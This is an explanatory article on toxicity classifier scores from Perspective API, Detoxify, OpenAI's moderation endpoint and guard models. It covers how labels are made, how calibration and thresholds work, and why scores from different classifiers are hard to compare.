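# Toxicity scores from classifiers: why they are hard to compare, and measures based on how people react

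## What is a toxicity score, and what is it used for?

A toxicity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a computer program gives a piece of text to indicate how toxic it is. The program, called a toxicity classifier, learns from examples that people have labelled and then scores texts that nobody has labelled. News sites use the scores to sort reader comments, and social scientists use them to study quarrels on social media. AI companies use them to remove toxic text from the data used to train language models, and later to check what those models write. For most of the past decade, the usual source of these scores was Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened in 2017.

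The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". This combines a judgement of tone with a prediction about behaviour, and a comment can fit one part without fitting the other. For example, friends who swear at each other over a football match are rude, but nobody leaves. A polite post arguing that some of its readers have no business in the country may well drive everyone out of the discussion.

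The people who labelled the examples worked from a slightly different definition than the public one. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reproduce their instructions, which covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments and also any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A rater could therefore mark a comment as toxic for either its tone or its likely effect, whereas the public definition requires both. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read. They also dispute the prediction that toxic comments make people leave, since some evidence suggests that toxic posts keep people reading.

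### One comment, from label to verdict

Before a classifier can score a comment like "Only an idiot would trust this mayor," its makers need many other comments that people have already labeled. One public collection holds 1.8 million comments that readers left on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw had crowd workers label them. The workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", without seeing any comment it replied to. Based on their ratings, 8% of the collection was toxic.

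Several raters' answers then have to be combined into one label, and the method matters. If seven out of ten raters call a news comment toxic, its label in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is 0.7, the share of raters who called it toxic. For Jigsaw's older collection of Wikipedia comments, the catalogue records only the majority verdict, so the same votes would give a label of 1, which doesn't show that three raters disagreed. Such disagreement is normal. Participants in the study behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

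The next step is to train the model. In the version that Rieder and Skop describe, Perspective turned each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. It fed these lists into a neural network, in effect a formula with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the formula's outputs come close to the human labels. Jigsaw later changed the network's design, but the principle stayed the same. Nobody writes rules about particular words, such as "idiot" or "mayor". Conversation AI, the Jigsaw project behind the tool, explained that the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

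Suppose Perspective gives the remark about the mayor a toxicity score of 0.78. On request, it also returns scores for insult, threat, profanity and a few other attributes. Jigsaw describes the toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so a high score does not mean that the insult is severe. We also can't assume that the score is calibrated, which would mean that human raters label 78 of every 100 comments with this score as toxic.

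Someone has to choose a threshold, and texts that score at or above it are treated as toxic. Coral, a commenting system that many newspapers use, sets the threshold at 0.8 by default. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose text exceeds the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator instead of being published. The remark about the mayor, at 0.78, appears at once. A researcher who uses 0.7, a common threshold, would count the same remark as toxic. Neither threshold is derived from a theory. When a user of another classifier, Detoxify, asked on GitHub where to put the threshold, the answer was that 0.7 sounded like a good start, but that it depended on one's tolerance for flagging harmless texts and for missing toxic ones.

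### The main tools

Detoxify is the most common open alternative to Perspective, and anyone can download it. The company Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free web service with a fixed list of thirteen categories of harmful content. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are downloadable language models that check a text against a policy the user writes. A researcher can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is toxic, or how toxic it is. A model used this way is called a language-model rater.

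All of these produce a verdict on toxicity or something near it, but they are meant to detect different things. A guard model has no fixed definition of what to detect until someone supplies one.

### Four uses

Toxicity scores were first used for moderation. Perspective grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw reasoned that abuse silences people and that human moderators cannot keep up. When Google launched Perspective with the post *When computers learn to swear*, the New York Times, an early partner, allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles. The scores let its moderators sort comments by toxicity and handle them in batches, and the Times then tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. The Spanish newspaper El País used the scores to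 warn people before they posted. Jigsaw advised against removing comments with no human involved, because such models always make some mistakes.

Researchers use classifiers to study more online discussion than any team of people could read. One study used them to test whether American politicians had become less civil on Twitter. In this kind of research, the findings come directly from the scores, whereas a moderator who uses a score can overrule it.

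Developers of language models use toxicity classifiers both before and after training. Before training, they score the documents in a collection and drop those that the classifier flags, as Google and DeepMind have both reported doing. After training, they score the model's output. For example, the test set RealToxicityPrompts contains the beginnings of sentences, which the language model continues, and Perspective scores the continuations. Hartmann and colleagues warn that using the same classifier for both can hide its errors. If Perspective wrongly flags a harmless dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training text, and developers won't see the loss when they score the output because Perspective repeats the error.

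The same authors surveyed how research papers use Perspective. They searched three bibliographic databases, followed the citations of the datasets they found, and ended with 241 papers.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test, usually as a baseline for other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading language models | 61 |
| Research on online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
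| Critiques of the tool | 18 |

The survey covers research, not newsrooms, so it does not include moderation. Its total number of papers is more reliable than its count for each category, because one author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from short extracts. A language model given the same extracts chose the same category only 80.3% of the time, although the author then rechecked every disagreement against the full paper. Even if some papers are in the wrong category, the survey leaves little doubt that researchers used Perspective as a tool (140 papers) more often than they studied it.

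### Why Perspective became the standard, and why it is closing

Perspective was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, accepted raw text, and covered 18 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Jigsaw raised the usage limits for researchers who asked, and it published more about its models than commercial providers usually do. It also helped that Google owned Perspective, the Wikimedia Foundation had collaborated on the early research, and the New York Times used it. Jigsaw now says that more than 1,000 partners use Perspective almost two billion times a day. The survey's figure of 500 million requests a day dates from 2021.

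Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, had built in Perspective, anyone who wanted results comparable with earlier ones had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers did not necessarily adopt it because it was the most valid tool. This conclusion supports their argument for a replacement that researchers would own, but they also acknowledge that Perspective, despite performing poorly in absolute terms, detected hate speech better than academic models did under realistic conditions.

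The Perspective service stops on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says this is because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It adds that its mission is moving on to new challenges, and it offers no direct help with migration. From January 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to get a new Perspective score or recompute an old one.

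### How well does a classifier agree with people?

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with those of human raters, and they often report the same four figures. In an invented set of 100 comments, for example, human raters call ten toxic, and the classifier flags twelve at some threshold.

| | Humans: toxic | Humans: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 6 | 6 |
| Classifier does not flag | 4 | 84 |

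*Precision* is the share of flagged comments that people labeled toxic, here 6 out of 12, or 0.5. *Recall* is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6. *F1* is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

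Instead counting how many comments a classifier gets right is misleading when toxic comments are rare. The classifier above gets 90 of the 100 comments right, but a program that never flagged anything would also get 90 right.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. If the stricter classifier flags only five comments and four of them are toxic, precision rises to 0.8, recall falls to 0.4, and F1 barely changes, at 0.53. Precision also depends on how common toxicity is in the collection. Suppose half the comments were toxic and the classifier still caught 60% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged one harmless comment in fifteen. Its precision would then be 0.9 instead of 0.5, even though the classifier had not improved. An F1 from one collection is therefore a poor guide to the F1 on another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a real case in which Perspective's F1 against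 human judgements of political incivility, on tweets by members of the US Congress, never rose above 0.33 at any threshold.

*Kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. Here the two raters are the classifier and the human verdict in the table, which agree on 90% of the comments. One labels 12% of comments "toxic" and the other 10%, so they would agree on 80.4% even if they assigned labels at random at those rates (both "toxic" on 1.2%, both "not toxic" on 79.2%). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that never flags anything. Researchers often calculate kappa between human raters as well, because when people agree only weakly with each other, it is harder to call a classifier's disagreement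 with their majority an error.

### Two different comparisons

People may compare toxicity scores to see how classifiers differ. For example, they run Perspective and Detoxify on the same comments and check where the scores differ, or which classifier's results are closer to human labels.

People also use a single classifier to compare language models or communities. HELM, for example, ranked 37 language models by the toxicity of their output. Such a ranking can be right even if the scores mean nothing in absolute terms, as long as the classifier makes the same mistakes on both sides and nobody changes it between measurements. Neither condition is safe to assume. Perspective tends to rate German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a German forum may look worse than a French one whose users are just as rude. Jigsaw has also sometimes retrained Perspective without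 announcing it.

Readers are most likely to confuse the two comparisons when they compare published figures. Suppose one paper reports that Perspective classified 4% of the comments on a forum as toxic, and another reports that Detoxify classified 7% as toxic on a different forum. The difference may come from the forums or from the classifiers, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

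## What does a score of 0.7 mean?

Even the scores of a single classifier are hard to interpret. Researchers have read a Perspective score of 0.7 as the share of people who would object to the text, as the chance that the text is toxic, and as the strength of its toxicity.

*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. This interpretation fits labels like those on Jigsaw's news comments, which record the share of raters who called a comment toxic. A model trained on such labels learns to predict that share. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) more cautiously treats the score as roughly the probability that a randomly chosen user would call the text toxic.

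In the second view, each comment is either toxic or not, and the score is the chance that it is toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) defends this view on the grounds that Jigsaw had calibrated the model.

The two views are not equivalent. Suppose 100 comments all score 0.7. The raters might split seven to three on every comment, or they might agree unanimously that 70 of the comments are toxic and 30 are not. In both cases, 70% of the individual verdicts are "toxic", so the cautious version holds. But if a majority vote decides, all 100 comments are toxic in the first case and only 70 in the second. Nobody can tell from the scores which case applies.

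The third view, that 0.7 measures how toxic a comment is, has the least support. A comment that everyone finds slightly rude should score near 1, and a veiled threat that half the readers miss should score near 0.5. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 participants rated comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Their ratings correlated only weakly with Perspective's scores (r = 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match).

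### Order, differences and ratios

How people can use a number depends on its type of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences also have meaning, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, such as weight, ratios also have meaning, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

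Probabilities are on a ratio scale, since an 80% chance is twice a 40% chance. If toxicity scores were true probabilities, a text with a score of 0.8 would be twice as likely to be toxic as one with 0.4, though not twice as toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, conclude that raw scores are usually only ordinal.

Even the ranking of comments by score matches people's judgments only on average. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although none of the survey's raters found it at all toxic. A tweet in capitals that called a political party a bunch of clowns scored only 0.48, although the raters found it quite toxic. Writing "nofuckingbody" without spaces lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.21.

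Many studies nevertheless average the scores, which requires at least an interval scale. For example, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averages five Perspective scores for each tweet.

### Calibration on a half-toxic collection

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(toxic | score = s) = s.

If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the texts it scores 0.7 are toxic according to the human labels. Likewise, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a weather forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated classifier may still be bad at telling toxic texts from non-toxic ones. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) count 7.6% of 1.25 million news comments as toxic, meaning that at least half of a comment's raters called it toxic. A classifier that gave all 1.25 million comments a score of 0.076 would be perfectly calibrated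 but useless for finding the toxic ones.

Calibration also depends on the collection of texts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite Jigsaw's 2017 release notes, the company normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not. Vidgen and colleagues understand that the main aim was to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model. So the argument in *RealToxicityPrompts* is right, with the limitation that the probability applies to a collection with a far higher share of toxic text than most real ones.

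Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 to 7% of toxic comments and 3% of harmless ones. In a collection with 1,000 of each, 70 toxic and 30 harmless comments get this score, so it is calibrated, because 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. In a collection of 10,000 news comments, of which 760 are toxic, about 53 toxic and 277 harmless comments would get this score at the same rates, so only 16% of the comments with a score of 0.7 would be toxic.

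The general rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. If p is the prevalence, the share of toxic texts in the new collection, then

odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p).

For a score of 0.7, the first factor is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With a prevalence of 7.6%, the second is 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. Their product gives odds of 0.19, which is a probability of 0.19/1.19, or 0.16. It also follows that a comment is more likely toxic than harmless only if its score is above 1 − p, which here is 0.924.

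The correction also shows that people with the same average score can have written different numbers of toxic comments. Suppose that, on the same news site, one person has written ten comments that score 0.1 and ten that score 0.9, and another has written twenty that score 0.5. Both average 0.5, but after the correction, we would expect the first to have written about four toxic comments and the second one or two.

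This assumes that the two collections differ only in prevalence. Toxic comments must score 0.7 equally often in both collections, and so must harmless ones. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) calls this assumption "stable class-conditional densities". It fails easily, for example if harmless comments on a gaming forum contain a lot of friendly swearing and perhaps 6% of them score 0.7 instead of 3%. With the same prevalence of 7.6%, the chance that a comment with this score is toxic then falls from 16% to 9%.

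The main alternative is to assume a stable calibration curve, which means that 0.7 corresponds to the same share of toxic texts in both collections, however common toxicity is in each. Wu and Resnick link the choice between the two assumptions to how the labels arise. A buyer forms an opinion of a product and then writes a review expressing it, so the label shapes the text and the first assumption is natural. When readers judge whether a review is helpful, the text comes first and shapes the label. Toxicity labels look more like this second case, which counts against the correction. But the calibration curve may still differ between collections, because texts that score 0.7 may be mostly insults in one and mostly harmless swearing in another.

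When researchers estimate changes in prevalence, assuming a stable curve dampens any change in the scores, while assuming stable densities exaggerates it and can produce estimates of 0% or 100%. The figure of 16% is therefore rough. To find out what 0.7 means in a particular collection, someone has to label a sample of it.

### A test on tweets to politicians

Vidgen and colleagues did this for 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They knew of only one earlier attempt, Jigsaw's own normalisation. They tested Perspective and a hate speech classifier that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017.

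For each classifier, they drew 1,000 tweets, 50 from every 0.05-wide band of its scores, so that high scores were as well represented as low ones. Five trained annotators labelled each sample without seeing the scores, using the definition given by the classifier's makers. Each tweet got the label most annotators chose. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.37 for toxicity. In the Perspective sample, one annotator labelled 12 tweets as toxic and another labelled 103.

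Perspective ranked the tweets well. A randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. But the scores were far too high to be probabilities. A tweet with a score of 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. Even the highest scores from the hate speech classifier corresponded to a probability of no more than 0.4.

To correct the scores, the researchers used two methods to fit a curve that turns each raw score into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. A Bayesian spline fits a smooth, flexible curve and also estimates how uncertain that curve is at each point. The two methods gave similar results. For Perspective, the uncertainty was greatest between about 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed most and where many researchers set their threshold.

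They checked the repair with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The outcome is 1 for a toxic tweet and 0 for a harmless one, so a prediction of 0.7 adds 0.09 if the tweet is toxic and 0.49 if it is not. On tweets they had not used for the fitting, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

A program that answered 0.5 every time would get a Brier score of 0.25, so the raw scores were no better as probabilities than that constant guess. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, though, because toxic tweets were rare. If a tenth of the tweets were toxic, answering 0.1 every time would bring the Brier score down to 0.09. Much of the gain probably came from lowering all the scores. The adjustment didn't make Perspective any better at distinguishing toxic tweets from harmless ones, as Vidgen and colleagues point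 out.

Their figure of 0.2 is close to the 0.16 calculated above for news comments, but this may be partly luck. The prevalence correction gives 0.2 only if about 10% of the tweets are toxic. Wu and Resnick estimate a similar rate, 9.39%, for Twitter comments on news topics in 2022. But one of the candidates, Ivan Lewis, received 3,700 tweets, and only ten of them scored above 0.7, so it's hard to believe that 10% of them, or 370, were toxic.

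### Whose perception?

If a score describes how people perceive a text, it depends on who those people are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants living in the United States each rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment. The researchers estimated how much each trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, with other traits held constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not important. They were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others attacked. Men and women hardly differed.

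These differences are large enough to change whether most readers find a comment toxic. If 40% of non-religious readers find it toxic, and the odds are 1.84 times as high for very religious readers, then about 55% of very religious readers find it toxic. "Seven out of ten people find this toxic" therefore means little unless we know which people were asked.

The survey is also a second check on calibration. The researchers chose comments by their Perspective scores, which changes how many comments fall in each band but not the share of toxic ones within it. The table counts a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The last column shows the prevalence correction for a collection in which 10% of comments are toxic, calculated for the middle of each band.

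| Perspective score | Judged toxic in the survey | Predicted by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% | 17% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% | 39% |
| 0.9–1.0 | about 50% | 68% |

The raw scores are again much too high as probabilities. The corrected scores don't fit well either, because people found more toxicity than predicted at low scores and less at high ones. Assuming a different prevalence would not help, since it would raise or lower all the corrected scores together. Swearing explains part of the mismatch. Among the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82% contained profanity that the participants did not mind. The comments it underrated most were often attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

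### Are guard models better calibrated?

Researchers can also extract a probability for each "safe" or "unsafe" verdict a guard model gives. To test these probabilities, they usually sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and measure the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct verdicts. The average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. A guard model that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error of 15%.

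Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve sets of labelled texts. Even the best had average errors of 14.4% when judging users' prompts and 11.4% when judging a model's responses. Most of the confidences they plotted for Llama Guard and WildGuard lay between 90% and 100%. A good result on one set is weak evidence that a model will do well on another, because errors varied widely between sets. The first Llama Guard's ranged from 9% to 68%.

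More recent results are mixed. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), extra training reduced the errors of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40%, but Llama Guard 3 still had errors of 23 to 29% on one benchmark. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its best-calibrated guard, while Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest at classification, had less reliable confidence scores.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the most encouraging figure. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single number, reduced the error of a guard that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before its verdict did much worse, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to choose a threshold. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless texts, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

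### Choosing a threshold

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) hold in *Toxic Bias* that a Perspective score has no meaning in absolute terms, and note that researchers therefore usually pick a threshold, generally between 0.5 and 0.7. A copy of Perspective's documentation on the website of ModsysML, a moderation tool, suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists and 0.9 or 0.95 for people who filter training data. The next table shows what some common thresholds mean after the prevalence correction, which is uncertain. The first prevalence is for the news comments, and the second is Wu and Resnick's estimate for YouTube comments on news topics.

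| Threshold | Example of use | Chance of toxicity at 7.6% prevalence | Chance at 12.9% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | RealToxicityPrompts | 8% | 13% |
| 0.7 | Social science | 16% | 26% |
| 0.8 | Coral's default | 25% | 37% |
| 0.9 | Social science, data filtering | 43% | 57% |
| 0.95 | Data filtering | 61% | 74% |

These are the chances for a text exactly at the threshold. Texts above it are more likely to be toxic, so the precision of the whole flagged set is higher.

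With calibrated probabilities, a moderator can set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If holding back a harmless comment is as bad as publishing a toxic one, it makes sense to hold back comments that are more likely toxic than not. At 7.6% prevalence, those are the comments with raw scores above 0.924. If publishing a toxic comment is four times as bad as holding back a harmless one, a 20% chance of toxicity is enough to hold a comment back, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.75.

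The best threshold also depends on the reader. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found the threshold that best separated the comments each participant wanted to see from those they did not, as measured by F1. The median threshold was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0, which flags everything. Personal thresholds raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68. Some of this gain may not carry over to new comments, because each person had rated only 20.

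In research, the choice of threshold can determine the finding. Ivan Lewis received two toxic tweets during the campaign at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7. The threshold also changed the periods in which he seemed to be under attack. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 and the recalibrated probabilities showed a similar pattern over time. The problem is therefore worst for people, groups or periods with few texts.

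Vidgen and colleagues recommend adding up the recalibrated probabilities instead of using a threshold. Fifty tweets that each have a 20% chance of being toxic count as ten toxic tweets. This works only after recalibration. If all 3,700 tweets to Lewis were harmless and each had a raw score of 0.05, adding up the raw scores would produce a count of 185 toxic tweets.

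## Why do two classifiers score the same text differently?

Even two calibrated classifiers can disagree about a text without either being wrong, because they may be predicting different things. The remark "Only an idiot would trust this mayor" is an insult, so a toxicity classifier should give it a high score, but a hate speech classifier should give it a low one, since most definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on people for their race, religion or another protected characteristic.

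### Toxicity, hate speech and policy violations

In social science, a "construct" is the explicitly defined thing that researchers set out to measure. Perspective's construct is toxicity. OpenAI built its moderation endpoint around its own policies, and rudeness is not one of the endpoint's thirteen categories. The two closest categories are "hate" and "harassment". OpenAI's *Moderations* defines "hate" as content that promotes hate based on race, gender, religion and similar traits, and "harassment" as harassing language towards any target. The remark about the mayor might count as harassment, or it might break no rule.

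A classifier can appear useless when it is tested against labels for something it wasn't designed to detect. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint on the same YouTube video titles, half of them labeled harmful. Perspective flagged 98% of the harmful titles with a precision of 50%, and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 87% with a precision of 54%, so Perspective must also have flagged about 97% of the harmless titles, and OpenAI's endpoint about 75%. Both had an F1 of 0.66, slightly lower than the score for flagging every title. But the harmful titles included clickbait and addictive content such as gambling, which neither classifier is designed to find. The thresholds must also have been very low, since so many harmless titles exceeded them.

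Political scientists often use toxicity scores to measure incivility. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) counts a US legislator's post as uncivil if Detoxify scores it above 0.82, a cutoff based on hand-labelled posts. It argues that people associate political incivility with rudeness, which is part of Perspective's definition of toxicity. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) relies on the other part of the definition, using Perspective to capture how incivility drives people out of discussions.

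Gervais, Dye and Chin tested this substitution in *Incivility or invalidity?* (2025), the study of congressional tweets that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Perspective's F1 never rose above 0.33 at any threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the low score. An F1 of 0.33 could mean, for example, that only a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil and that Perspective found only a third of the uncivil ones. The rarity of incivility may explain part of the result, since F1 tends to be lower for rare targets. No more than a fifth of the tweets can have been uncivil, because otherwise a threshold of 0, which flags everything, would have given an F1 above 0.33.

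In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), people perceived clear differences in incivility between three American news programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell the programmes apart. It often mistook the mention of a group's identity for incivility, which is a serious problem in American politics, where people constantly talk about groups. Perspective can also miss incivility that contains no rude words. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) instead uses the language model GPT-4.1, with a definition of incivility that includes contempt and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy. Under this definition, a calm, polite tweet saying that the other party has no right to govern would probably be uncivil.

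Hartmann and colleagues do not object to every such substitution. Some researchers use Perspective's identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech, and they usually acknowledge that the two differ. The problem is worse when researchers set out to study hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models but measure toxicity instead, and never mention the difference.

### Training examples

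Two classifiers built to measure the same thing can still disagree because they learned from different examples. Perspective's training data includes comments from Wikipedia talk pages and the New York Times, each labelled by three to ten crowd workers. Insults that are common on a gaming forum may be rare in both sources. Different raters would also have produced different labels, since people's judgements vary with their religion and their experience of abuse.

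A classifier's scores depend on the examples used to train it. According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to an earlier model's training data raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier gets 1. It depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so the new examples must have changed their ranking, not just moved all the scores up or down.

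The share of toxic examples in the collection used for calibration can change a classifier's scores without changing how it ranks texts. Suppose two classifiers use the same evidence, but one is calibrated on a collection that is 50% toxic and the other on a collection that is 8% toxic. By the prevalence correction, a text that gets 0.7 from the first gets 0.17 from the second, and each score is correct for its own collection.

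Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, whereas Unitary trained Detoxify on competition data with far fewer toxic comments. This may be one reason why Detoxify's scores tend to be lower than Perspective's.

### Ways of producing the number

Perspective has an overall toxicity score, but OpenAI's endpoint only scores individual categories. In a sample output from OpenAI, a text gets 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. To get a single number to compare with Perspective's, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* used the highest category score. With this method, a friendly but sexually explicit message can get the same score as a racist one.

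A text's highest category score can differ from the chance that the text breaks at least one rule. Suppose a text gets 0.4 for hate and 0.4 for harassment, and both are true probabilities. The highest score is 0.4, but the chance of at least one violation is 0.4 only if such texts always break both rules or neither, and it rises to 0.8 if they never break both.

OpenAI has changed how it describes these scores. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older documentation saying that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". With its 2024 model, OpenAI began to describe them as calibrated, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says they "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies. In a guide that covers the newer models, OpenAI calls a score the model's confidence that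 a text violates the policy, and warns that custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration over time. Even if the scores are well calibrated, a hate score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the text breaks OpenAI's rule on hate and doesn't measure how many readers would find the text toxic.

Before a guard model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. This probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so a score of 0.7 is much less common than with Perspective.

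A language model can instead be asked to rate text, for example from 0 to 100. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, GPT-4.1 rates tweets from 0 to 3, with 1 for mild incivility. Dividing these ratings by 3 would put them on the same scale as classifier scores, but only four values would be possible. The numbers would also differ in meaning, because a middling rating indicates moderate incivility, while a middling probability from a classifier indicates doubt. The study instructs the model to rate an unclear tweet 0, whereas a classifier might well give it 0.5.

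### Why agreement on the ranking is not enough

Two classifiers can put texts in the same order and still disagree about which of two collections is more toxic on average. Suppose classifier B returns the square of classifier A's score, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. Squaring never changes the order of scores between 0 and 1, so A and B rank all texts alike. Now suppose A scores both texts in one collection 0.5, and scores the two texts in another collection 0.1 and 0.8. The first collection has the higher average under A (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average under B (0.325 against 0.25).

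| Collection | Scores from A | Mean under A | Scores from B | Mean under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.01 and 0.64 | 0.325 |

X is more toxic according to A, and Y is more toxic according to B. The rankings differ because squaring reduces a score of 0.5 by half but a score of 0.8 by only a fifth, which raises the relative score of the collection with the one very high score.

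Counting flagged texts doesn't help if both classifiers use the same threshold. At 0.5, A flags both texts in X and one in Y, while B flags none in X and one in Y. The counts agree only if B's threshold is the square of A's, here 0.25. We know the formula that connects the two classifiers in this example, but nobody knows the formula for real classifiers.

Some comparisons can't reverse in this way. If X has at least as large a share of texts above every threshold as Y does, then X's mean score is at least as high as Y's under any classifier that ranks the texts in the same order. The example doesn't meet this condition because X has more texts above 0.4 but Y has more above 0.6.

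A high correlation between classifiers does not rule out a reversal either. Across the four texts, the correlation between A and B is 0.96. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports lower correlations for real classifiers. On a sample of 5 million American political tweets, the correlation was 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other, which is 72% for Perspective and Detoxify and 52% for Perspective and OpenAI. Some of the agreement between Perspective and Detoxify is unsurprising, because both were trained on Jigsaw's data and may share its errors.

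Correlations also don't show whether one classifier gives higher scores than another overall. On these same tweets, the average score was 0.19 from Perspective, 0.11 from Detoxify and 0.12 from OpenAI. A researcher using Perspective would therefore have reported an average about 1.7 times as high as one using Detoxify. The averages from Detoxify and OpenAI are almost equal, but this is not evidence that they give high scores to the same texts.

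For some questions, this level of agreement is good enough. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* found that removing toxic tweets changes which subjects people discuss, regardless of which of the three classifiers was used. The choice of classifier is more likely to affect a conclusion that depends on a small difference between two groups.

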